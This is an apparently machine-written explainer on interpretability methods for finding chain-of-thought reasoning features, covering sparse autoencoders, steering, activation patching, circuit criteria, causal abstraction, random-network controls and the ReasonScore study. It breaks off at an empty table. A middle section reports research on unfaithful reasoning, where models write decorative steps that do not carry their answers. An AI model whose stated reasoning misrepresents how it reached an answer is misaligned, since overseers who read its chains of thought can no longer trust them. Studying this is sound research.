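# Can interpretability find the features behind chain-of-thought reasoning, and what would count as success?

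## Chain of thought, features and the tools for studying them

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. Models that write such steps solve harder problems in mathematics, programming and science than models that answer at once, and developers now train models to write long ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computation, and they have looked for the parts of these models that do the reasoning. Much of their work concerns features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that are active on some inputs and not others.

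A researcher might find a feature that is active whenever a model writes "Wait, let me check". The feature may be part of how the model checks its work, or it may just respond to the word "wait", which is common in reasoning text and rare elsewhere. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* how a feature for the word could mislead researchers. It would distinguish reasoning text from other text, and amplifying it would make the model write "wait" more often, perhaps followed by text that looks like reconsideration. But that text would come from patterns the model had already learned, and the feature itself would carry no information about the reasoning.

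Cues are words and phrases, such as "wait" and "let us", that tend to accompany reasoning but are not themselves reasoning. A reasoning detector is a feature that is active when reasoning text is present, whether or not the model uses the feature to reason. A reasoning mechanism is internal computation that carries out an inference step, so that changing it changes the model's conclusion in a predictable way.

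### How models come to write long chains of thought

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write intermediate results in a chain of thought and use them later. Researchers first obtained such chains by prompting models with a few worked examples or with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Developers make a reasoning model by training a base model further to write long chains of thought. The full text of one chain is called a reasoning trace.

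One training route is reinforcement learning, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a base model and trained R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the required markers, regardless of what the reasoning contained. Training then made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, weighting each by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all have the right format, each correct one gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew longer, and at one point the model suddenly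 began using the word "wait" more often.

The other route is distillation, which trains a model by imitation. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 training samples and trained smaller models to reproduce them. Some 600,000 were reasoning samples, for which it kept only correct responses. Distillation can work better than reinforcement learning on a small model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, reports DeepSeek's comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models, in which the distilled model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME and the one trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Interpretability researchers often work on the distilled models because few of them can run the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

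The "wait" problem depends partly on how the model was trained. Reinforcement learning strengthens a habit of writing "wait" when the habit occurs alongside correct answers. In imitation, every token of the larger model's trace is a training target, so the smaller model learns to write "wait" where the larger one did, whether or not it also learns to check anything.

### Activations, attention and MLP layers

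For every token, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

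Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, through many small units called attention heads. An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) processes the information within a single position. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, one layer does this to an activation x:

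x_mid = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of attention. The prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends at a second "Aunt". Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", because attention heads at the last position attend to the earlier name and copy it.

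### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers inside a model are hard to interpret. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, cite one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and spread each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network trained to undo this. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B has dictionaries with 8 or 32 times as many features as there are numbers in the activation.

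An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation z into a list h of feature strengths, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximation ẑ of the activation:

h = ReLU(z · W_enc + b_enc)

ẑ = h · W_dec + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms are numbers that the SAE learns, and each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

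loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant α times the sum of the feature strengths, and this penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, z = (3, 4), and a dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let α be 0.1 and ignore the b terms. An encoder that took the dot product of z with each direction separately would return the strengths 3, 4 and 5. The table compares these strengths with some better ones.

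| Feature strengths h | Reconstruction ẑ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 | 1.2 | 26.2 |
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 4.95) | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The first list rebuilds the activation at twice its size. The second and third both rebuild it exactly, but the one that uses a single feature has a smaller penalty. The last row has the lowest loss, although its reconstruction is slightly off, because understating the strength a little reduces the penalty by more than it adds to the reconstruction error. Shu and colleagues call this shrinkage bias. A Top-K SAE avoids it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest strengths. With K = 1, it would keep the 5, set the 3 and the 4 to zero, and rebuild (3, 4) exactly.

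This loss doesn't measure what the model's later layers do with the activation. A feature can therefore help reconstruct activations well but play no part in producing the answer. For example, Shu and colleagues report that changing features that correlate with grammatical structure often leaves a model's predictions unchanged.

Training also doesn't label features, so researchers have to name them. They usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and look for what they share, or list the output words that its direction makes more likely. Both methods tend to favour explanations based on particular words. If the top passages for a feature all contain "Wait, let me check", researchers cannot tell from the passages alone whether the feature tracks the act of checking or the phrase.

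### Selecting features and intervening on them

A dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, so researchers need a way to pick candidates. In contrastive selection, they run the model on reasoning text and on other text, and keep the features that are more active on the reasoning text. Ma and colleagues record each feature's highest activation in each passage and compute Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for the two kinds of text divided by the pooled standard deviation. A feature that averages 4 on mathematical reasoning traces and 1 on ordinary web pages, with a pooled standard deviation of 2, has d = 1.5. That is a large difference, but a feature for the word "wait" could easily score that high.

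Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text. Ma and colleagues replace the activation x with x + γ · f_max · w, where w is the feature's direction, f_max is its highest activation on reasoning text and γ is the chosen strength. Kamath and colleagues did something similar inside attention heads. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and found features that marked the correct option. To test whether the model used these features to choose, they turned them down on option B and up on a wrong option, and observed how the model's answer changed.

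Activation patching copies activations, or feature values, from one run of the model into another. For example, two runs might use the same word problem, except that a girl with 5 apples buys 3 more in the first and 7 more in the second. A researcher copies the activation at one layer and one token from the second run into the first. If the first run's answer changes from 8 to 12, that activation carried the number of apples bought, or something computed from it. If the answer doesn't change, the information reached it by another path.

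Ablation removes a feature or component to see what changes. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the input that certain attention heads received at the first "Sally", the model stopped completing the prompt with "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, and suspected that other heads compensated when only a few stopped attending. When they held the remaining heads' attention fixed, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a component, because other components may compensate for its removal.

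In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire trained two SAEs on the full DeepSeek-R1, one on general reasoning and one on mathematics, in an early attempt to apply these tools to a very large reasoning model. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* shows a handful of hand-picked features, including some for backtracking, where the model abandons one line of work and tries another. In its two steering examples, amplifying a "division" feature interfered with the question "What is 1024 times 2?", and an "answer quickly" feature cut short the model's deliberation about the meaning of life. Steering failed from the first token of the chain of thought and worked only after the model had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". With some features, stronger steering first returned the model to its ordinary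 behaviour and only later made it incoherent. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically. Its examples show that the features can influence what R1 writes, but not that R1 uses the backtracking features to decide when to backtrack. Other groups have since released SAEs for smaller reasoning models, including a set for a distilled version of R1 that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists as Llama Scope R1.

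SAEs describe activations, which are the results of computation. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates the computation in an MLP layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input and, like an SAE, has only a few features active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that a substantial fraction of the active features in late layers closely matched single neurons already in the model.

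Researchers can link transcoder features into an attribution graph, which shows which features contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs from transcoders that write to several layers at once. They counted around a hundred active features per token, so a graph is readable only after heavy pruning.

### When the written steps carry the answer

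A model's chain of thought may not match the computation that produced its answer, even when the chain is correct. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) draws this distinction with small arithmetic problems. If the question, step and answer are all consistent, the model may have used the step, or it may have worked out the answer directly from the question and written the step without using it. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by replacing the step with one that contradicts the question. A model that works strictly step by step will answer from the altered step, while one that skips the step will answer from the question.

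In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (September 2026), Jia and Mu tried a version of this on three existing models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several written steps, altered one step, cut the chain off there and made the model continue. In one example, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples", giving 5 + 3 = 8, and the altered step changes the 3 to 7, giving 12. The model may still answer 8 without mentioning the change, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass, and in that case the written chain was decorative. It may instead conclude that she has 12 apples, which is error propagation and means the chain was load-bearing. Or it may object that the problem said 3, which is self-correction.

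The table shows the rate of error propagation, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice knowledge questions, and BIG-Bench Hard has a mix of puzzles chosen because they are difficult.

| Test | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
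| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For Gemma and Llama, the answer depends more on the chain as the task gets harder for the model. Jia and Mu altered numbers in GSM8K but inserted false statements in the other two tests, which could have skewed the comparison, so they ran further tests on Gemma. False statements in GSM8K propagated only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in a hard multi-step arithmetic task propagated 64.5% of the time, so difficulty matters far more than the kind of alteration. The distilled reasoning model propagated fewer errors than the other two models on nearly every test, but it also propagated more of them where its accuracy was lower. Jia and Mu kept only its longer chains, so its exact rates are not directly comparable with Gemma's.

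The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Another language model sorted the continuations into the three groups, and how it separated bypass from self-correction depended on the wording of its instructions. Among continuations without error propagation, the share it counted as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators agreed in all 500 cases they read about whether an error had propagated. On a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they found propagation in 24% of cases, compared with 44% for the automatic sorting. Their rate was still higher than the 15% they found for MMLU and the 0% for GSM8K. The three models Jia and Mu tested are all small, and none has 70 billion parameters or more.

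A model that bypasses its chain of thought may still be describing its reasoning accurately. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a related study that removes steps instead of altering them, acknowledges that if a model has several redundant routes to an answer, its written steps would look decorative on such a test even if it reasoned along all of them. Gemma may add 5 and 3 internally the same way it does in writing, in which case the chain is an accurate record that the model does not need. Jia and Mu's experiment measures how the text affects the answer, so it does not settle whether the text reflects the model's internal computation.

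They looked inside Gemma for signs of what it would do with an altered step, and ran into the "wait" problem themselves. Their first labelling rule counted a continuation as self-correction if it contained "wait" or "actually". A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, matched those labels 99.9% of the time. But some of the inserted false statements contained such words, so the rule had mislabelled them. With better labels and the same activations, the probe's accuracy fell to 75.0%. Steering along a probe's direction had almost no effect. None of the 726 steered runs on cases of silent bypass changed to a wrong answer, and random directions had about as much effect as the probe's. A stronger intervention along eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

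## What would count as finding a reasoning mechanism

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for what they call a genuine reasoning feature, and found no feature that met all of them. The feature must be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. It must stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases common in reasoning traces, such as "therefore" or "let us consider". Its activity must also not change much when someone rewords the reasoning or changes its tone but keeps the logic.

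A feature for the word "wait" would meet the first condition but not the second. A feature for numbered steps would not meet the third condition, because the same argument can be written as continuous prose.

All three conditions concern only the text on which a feature is active, not what the model does with the feature. Suppose a feature is active exactly when the text contains an inference, however the inference is worded, but no later layer reads the feature. It would meet all three conditions perfectly, but removing it would not change what the model writes, so it would not be part of any reasoning mechanism. Even if later layers did read it, they might use it only to choose a formal tone.

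A real mechanism could also fail the conditions. The components that add 5 and 3 in a word problem might also add them when the model completes a shop receipt, which few people would call reasoning. The conditions are a good test of whether to call something a "reasoning feature", but finding a mechanism takes experiments that change the model's internal activity.

### Necessity, sufficiency and controls

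A feature is necessary for a conclusion if removing it stops the model from reaching that conclusion. It is sufficient if putting its value into another run produces the conclusion there. Necessity tests tend to miss relevant features because other components may compensate for the loss. Sufficiency tests tend to give false positives because pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change what it writes.

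Researchers therefore need to test whether the effect came from the particular direction they chose or just from pushing the activations at all. They can repeat the experiment with random directions of the same length or, if they changed a whole group of directions, with a random group of the same size. Jia and Mu's steering failed this test, because random directions had about as much effect as the ones they found with their probe.

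What steering changes also matters. Steering that only makes a chain of thought longer or more hesitant has not changed its conclusion. Ma and colleagues point out that simple interventions on a model's word choice and output length have produced large gains on reasoning benchmarks, so better scores don't show that a feature takes part in reasoning. Worse scores are weak evidence too, because many kinds of damage make a model less accurate.

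The most informative result is a specific new answer that the researcher predicted. In the apple problem, a random disturbance might well produce a wrong answer, but it would rarely produce 12, the answer that follows from buying 7 apples.

### Criteria for a circuit

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found a circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to complete sentences about two people. For example, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, which they called name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

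A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", which averaged 3.56 in the full model. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name belongs in a certain place while preserving the fact that a name belongs there.

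Write M for the full model, C for the circuit and F for the average performance of either. K is a set of components that the researcher removes, and C \ K means the circuit without them. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs about as well as the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the two still perform alike after the same removals, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K taken from the circuit.
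- **Minimality:** every component v matters in some situation, so for each v there is a set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A circuit can be perfectly faithful but incomplete when a model has two routes to the same answer. Suppose either route alone gives full performance, and a researcher has found only the first. If the researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit stops working but the model still performs the task, which exposes the missing route. A circuit with both routes is complete. It is also minimal, because every component of one route is essential once the other route is removed.

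When Wang and colleagues removed all of GPT-2's name mover heads at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A researcher who relied on that removal alone would have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

The 26-head circuit includes eight of these backup heads and is fairly faithful, reaching 87% of the model's performance. Every component had a measurable effect in some situation, though for some it was only about 1% of the model's performance. The circuit did worse on completeness, because although random removals revealed no large gap between it and the model, a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the model's original score. Faithfulness alone would have favoured a simpler circuit without the backups, whose performance was 0.1 from the full model's instead of 0.46. That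 circuit is a worse explanation, because random removals easily showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their account of how the model selects a name.

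### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and collaborators developed, is the strictest standard. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, states which part of the network holds each of its intermediate values, and tests whether changing those parts has the effect the algorithm predicts. This test is called an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the result in advance.

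For a model that adds three numbers, the proposed algorithm might be to add the first two to get a running total, and then add the third. The researcher believes a certain activation holds the running total. In one run, the problem is 5 + 3 + 4, so the running total is 8 and the answer is 12. In another, the problem is 2 + 7 + 6, so the running total is 9 and the answer is 15. The researcher copies the activation from the second run into the first and reads the new answer.

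| What the copied activation carries | New answer in the first run |
|---|---|
| The running total | 9 + 4 = 13 |
| Only the second number | 5 + 7 + 4 = 16 |
| The final answer | 15 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 12 |

Only 13 supports the proposed algorithm. An experiment that just asked whether the answer changed would have counted 15 and 16 as successes too.

The researcher repeats this with many pairs of problems. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that at 100% the algorithm faithfully describes the network under the interventions performed. Scores that high are uncommon. In their work on how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task, they report about 85%, even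 on unfamiliar kinds of input.

A high score does not rule out a different algorithm that scores just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) uses a tiny network to show how such ties arise and how interventions can sometimes break them. The network's input is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's behaviour, as does a circuit with only B or one with both. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

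If the input is 0 and A is forced to 1, the value it has when the input is 1, the network outputs 1, whereas a circuit with only B would output 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both units. The researchers knew which interventions would distinguish the explanations here, but finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem.

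### Probes and random networks

A probe can read information from activations that the model never uses, and a flexible probe can learn the answers by itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect the second problem. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, the control task gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The probe can get these labels right only by memorising which word has which label. If the probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the arbitrary labels, its first score is weak evidence about the model. A large gap between the scores is better evidence that the activations represent parts of speech, but it doesn't show that the model uses them.

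Méloux and colleagues recommend running the whole analysis on a network with random weights as a broader control. Their paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. A random network serves the same purpose as the salmon, since it has learned nothing for an analysis to find.

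One study trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model, and of 100 copies with random weights. At every layer, the probes on the trained model did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than the probes on the random copies. Much of the information is already in the words, and random layers preserve it. Some results do pass this control. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. When the probes predicted the locations of places from their names, the last layers of another trained model clearly outperformed random ones.

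The test gives a p-value of (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + the number of random networks). With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test need not take much compute. Méloux and colleagues consider it a low bar. It is still relevant to reasoning features, because in a 2025 study they cite, SAEs found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

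### Misleading subspaces

Researchers often copy only part of an activation, such as its component along one direction or a set of directions (a subspace). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that copying a subspace can change the output in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could have an effect but is always 0, and the third carries x to the output.

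Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5, along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. The two activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the first, which gives (3, 2, 1), an activation that no input could produce. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the third unit, even though the third unit hasn't changed. The output changes because the patch converts a difference in the first unit, which the network ignores, into activity in the second, which is normally inactive.

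Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They trained a direction in one MLP layer to carry the order of the two names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although patching the entire layer slightly increased that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. After the same kind of removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

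Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks spread information over many units. They argue that the removal check would reject even the third unit of the small network, because patching along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 only because they leave the remaining direction shorter than unit length. They write that rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the discrepancy larger, but in this example rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the patch then gives 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the check, so in a network this small the check does not distinguish it from the third unit.

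Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. The direction in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer alone. The comparison with patching the entire layer is hard to dismiss, whichever measure is used. If the layer normally carried the order of the names to the output, patching all of it should have had an effect in the same direction.

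### Patterns without causes

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these controls to claims about reasoning. It studied latent reasoning models, which replace written steps with "latent thoughts", vectors that the model feeds back into itself before answering. Earlier researchers had found patterns in these vectors that looked like reasoning. In a model called Coconut, the vectors seemed to show a search through several possible paths in a graph, and in another, CODI, they seemed to contain the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

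Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on Coconut's schedule but gave it fixed, learned tokens in place of the vectors that Coconut feeds back. The control showed the same search pattern as Coconut. On arithmetic, its thought positions matched correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. The patterns were real but were not evidence for the mechanisms researchers had inferred from them.

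They then removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut did not need its thoughts on the graph puzzles, where it had appeared to search, but they mattered a great deal on arithmetic. However, one version with an altered training schedule did better on arithmetic without its thoughts, improving from 30.8% to 39.1%.

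Aswal and colleagues also identified the directions in each thought to which the model's errors were most sensitive, and compared them with random subspaces of the same size. On arithmetic, removing the sensitive directions reduced accuracy, while removing random ones had almost no effect. But strongly amplifying either kind changed a similar number of answers, so amplification alone would have made random directions look important. On the graph puzzles, strongly amplifying the sensitive directions changed many more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random ones, so its thoughts could influence an answer that did not depend on them. These were small models, and Aswal and colleagues consider causal influence necessary for a mechanism but not proof of one.

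### One feature, a subspace or a circuit

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to single features. Reasoning might be spread over many features, or one feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. They also give a mathematical reason why an SAE might capture a cue but lose the reasoning. Suppose the cue has a strength of 3 along one direction, and the content of the reasoning has the same overall size but varies randomly over 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.3 in each. With a sparsity penalty of 1, the best code reduces every strength by 0.5 and sets those below 0.5 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 2.5, but about nine in ten of the other strengths become zero, and only about 3% of the content's total squared size survives. Real reasoning is not random variation, so this example shows how an SAE could miss reasoning but doesn't prove that SAEs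 do.

The structure a researcher should look for depends on the claim. Whether to backtrack is a yes-or-no decision, so a single direction could represent it, much as one direction in GPT-2 represents the order of two names. A running total can take many values, so a researcher would normally look for a set of features or a subspace. A single feature that is active whenever the model adds cannot distinguish a total of 8 from a total of 9 unless its strength varies with the total. To explain how the model computes the total and then uses it, the researcher needs a circuit.

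Larger subspaces and circuits are also easier to fit to the data by accident. Méloux and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can match an algorithm to a network that doesn't implement it. A 50-dimensional subspace should therefore have to outperform random 50-dimensional subspaces, and a circuit should have to outperform other circuits of its size.

The criteria below run roughly from evidence about what a feature represents to evidence about what the model computes.

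| Criterion | Test | What passing would show |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to reasoning | Compare activity on reasoning text and other text | The feature separates the two kinds of text |
| Inactive on cues alone | Insert cues into other text | The feature does not simply follow those words |
| Stable under paraphrase | Reword the reasoning and keep its logic | The feature does not depend on one phrasing |
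| Better than controls | Use random networks, random directions and sets of matched size | The result is specific to the trained model and the chosen directions |
| Necessary | Remove the feature and check for backups | The model relies on it |
| Sufficient | Put its value into another run, within the normal range | It can produce the effect |
| Changes the conclusion | Predict a particular new answer, then intervene | It carries content that the model uses in the inference |
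| Faithful, complete and minimal | Run the circuit alone, then remove parts from both circuit and model | The circuit accounts for the behaviour, including backups, without idle parts |
| Matches an algorithm | Perform interchange interventions on many pairs of inputs | The algorithm predicts the network's answers under those interventions |

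## The ReasonScore study of features tied to reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, made the strongest early claim to have found reasoning features. They argued that certain words mark when a model is reasoning, and searched an SAE for features that are active around those words. They then amplified some of these features to see whether the model solved more problems. In the abstract of the first version, from March 2025, they promised "the first mechanistic account of reasoning in LLMs", but in the later version they call the work a first step.

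### Turning words into a score

DeepSeek-R1 uses some words far more often than ordinary written solutions do. Galichin and colleagues compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and ranked words by the difference in frequency. They took about 40 words from the top of the ranking, dropped those common in printed books, and picked ten of the rest by hand, guided partly by research on how people explore ideas in classroom discussion. *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models* (Khamadeev and Galichin, 2025) gives "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples.

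A feature's ReasonScore compares its share of the SAE's activity near these words with its share elsewhere. "Near" means from two tokens before the word to three tokens after it, because a feature involved in a change of direction might be active just before or after the word. The share is the feature's average activation on those tokens divided by the sum of all features' averages there.

ReasonScore = (share near the words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

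H = −(Σ p_r log p_r) / log 10

Here p_r is the feature's average activation near the word r, divided by the sum of its averages for all ten words. The entropy H measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the words, from 0 if it is active near only one to 1 if it is equally active near all ten. The exponent 0.7 sets how much an uneven spread lowers the score, and Galichin and colleagues chose it as a reasonable default.

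The table works through four invented features.

| Feature is active on | Share near the words | Share elsewhere | H | H^0.7 | ReasonScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words equally | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Two of the words equally | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.43 | +0.07 |
| "Wait" only | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Sums in the middle of equations | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1 | 1 | −0.30 |

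The entropy term deals with the simplest problem, since a feature for only the word "wait" gets a negative score. But a feature for hesitant words in general would score very well, as would one for R1's chatty style. The feature for sums has the lowest score of the four, although it might contribute the most to producing the answer. ReasonScore therefore favours features tied to a model's comments on its work and could miss features that carry out the reasoning steps.

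Some of the same researchers later found that comparing texts can easily pick out superficial features. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. They found 50 SAE features in it that were consistently more active on traces from reasoning models than on solutions from other mathematical models. Of these, 40 (80%) responded to formatting, such as spaces, punctuation and special characters, and only ten to mathematical content or the structure of a solution. The 80% figure does not carry over to ReasonScore, because this study used no word list and its model grades solutions instead of writing them.

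### From 200 candidates to 46 features

Galichin and colleagues applied the score to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. They trained their SAE on the output of layer 19, about 60% of the way through the model, using a billion tokens, half from chatbot conversations and half from R1's reasoning traces. The SAE had 65,536 features, 16 for every number in the activation. It used about 85 features per token and accounted for 84.2% of the variance in the activations.

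The researchers scored the features on 10 million tokens of reasoning traces and kept the top 0.3%, which gave 200 candidates. They examined each by hand. To qualify, a feature had to be active on a recognisable concept, appear in various reasoning tasks, and raise or lower the scores of output words in a way that made sense for reasoning. They accepted 46 features, which they interpreted as representing uncertainty, exploration of alternatives or reflection on earlier steps. The other 154 were too ambiguous to classify with confidence.

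As a second check, they steered each of the 46 features at strengths from −4 to 4 and asked GPT-4o to describe how the text changed. The descriptions fell into groups such as self-correction, thoroughness and numerical checking, with only five features left in a mixed group. This shows that the features affect what the model writes. But like the passages and output words used in the manual check, the descriptions don't show whether a feature makes the model reconsider or only sound as if it does. When Ma and colleagues inserted a few words into ordinary text, many features from the same SAE became active.

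The example that gave the paper its title shows that steering can lengthen the model's reasoning without changing its answer. The problem is to find the polar coordinates of (0, 3). Without steering, the model reasons for about 1,500 tokens and answers (3, π/2). With steering, it reasons for about 2,000 tokens, writes "I think I've covered all the bases here", lists the checks it has made and gives the same answer.

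### What steering did to accuracy

Galichin and colleagues first steered each of the 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least 0.5 percentage points. Another 29 changed it little, with losses of at most 2 points, and the other eight lowered it by up to 4 points. Half a point is only two or three problems, and the unsteered model's score could easily vary by that much between two runs.

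They then tested the nine best features, along with one that shortened the traces, on MATH-500, the 2024 AIME (30 problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 difficult science questions). The model attempted each problem four times, and they scored its most common answer. They used a steering strength of 2, which means they added each feature's direction at twice its highest normal activation. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, for the seven features with published results, with the change in average trace length in brackets.

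| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
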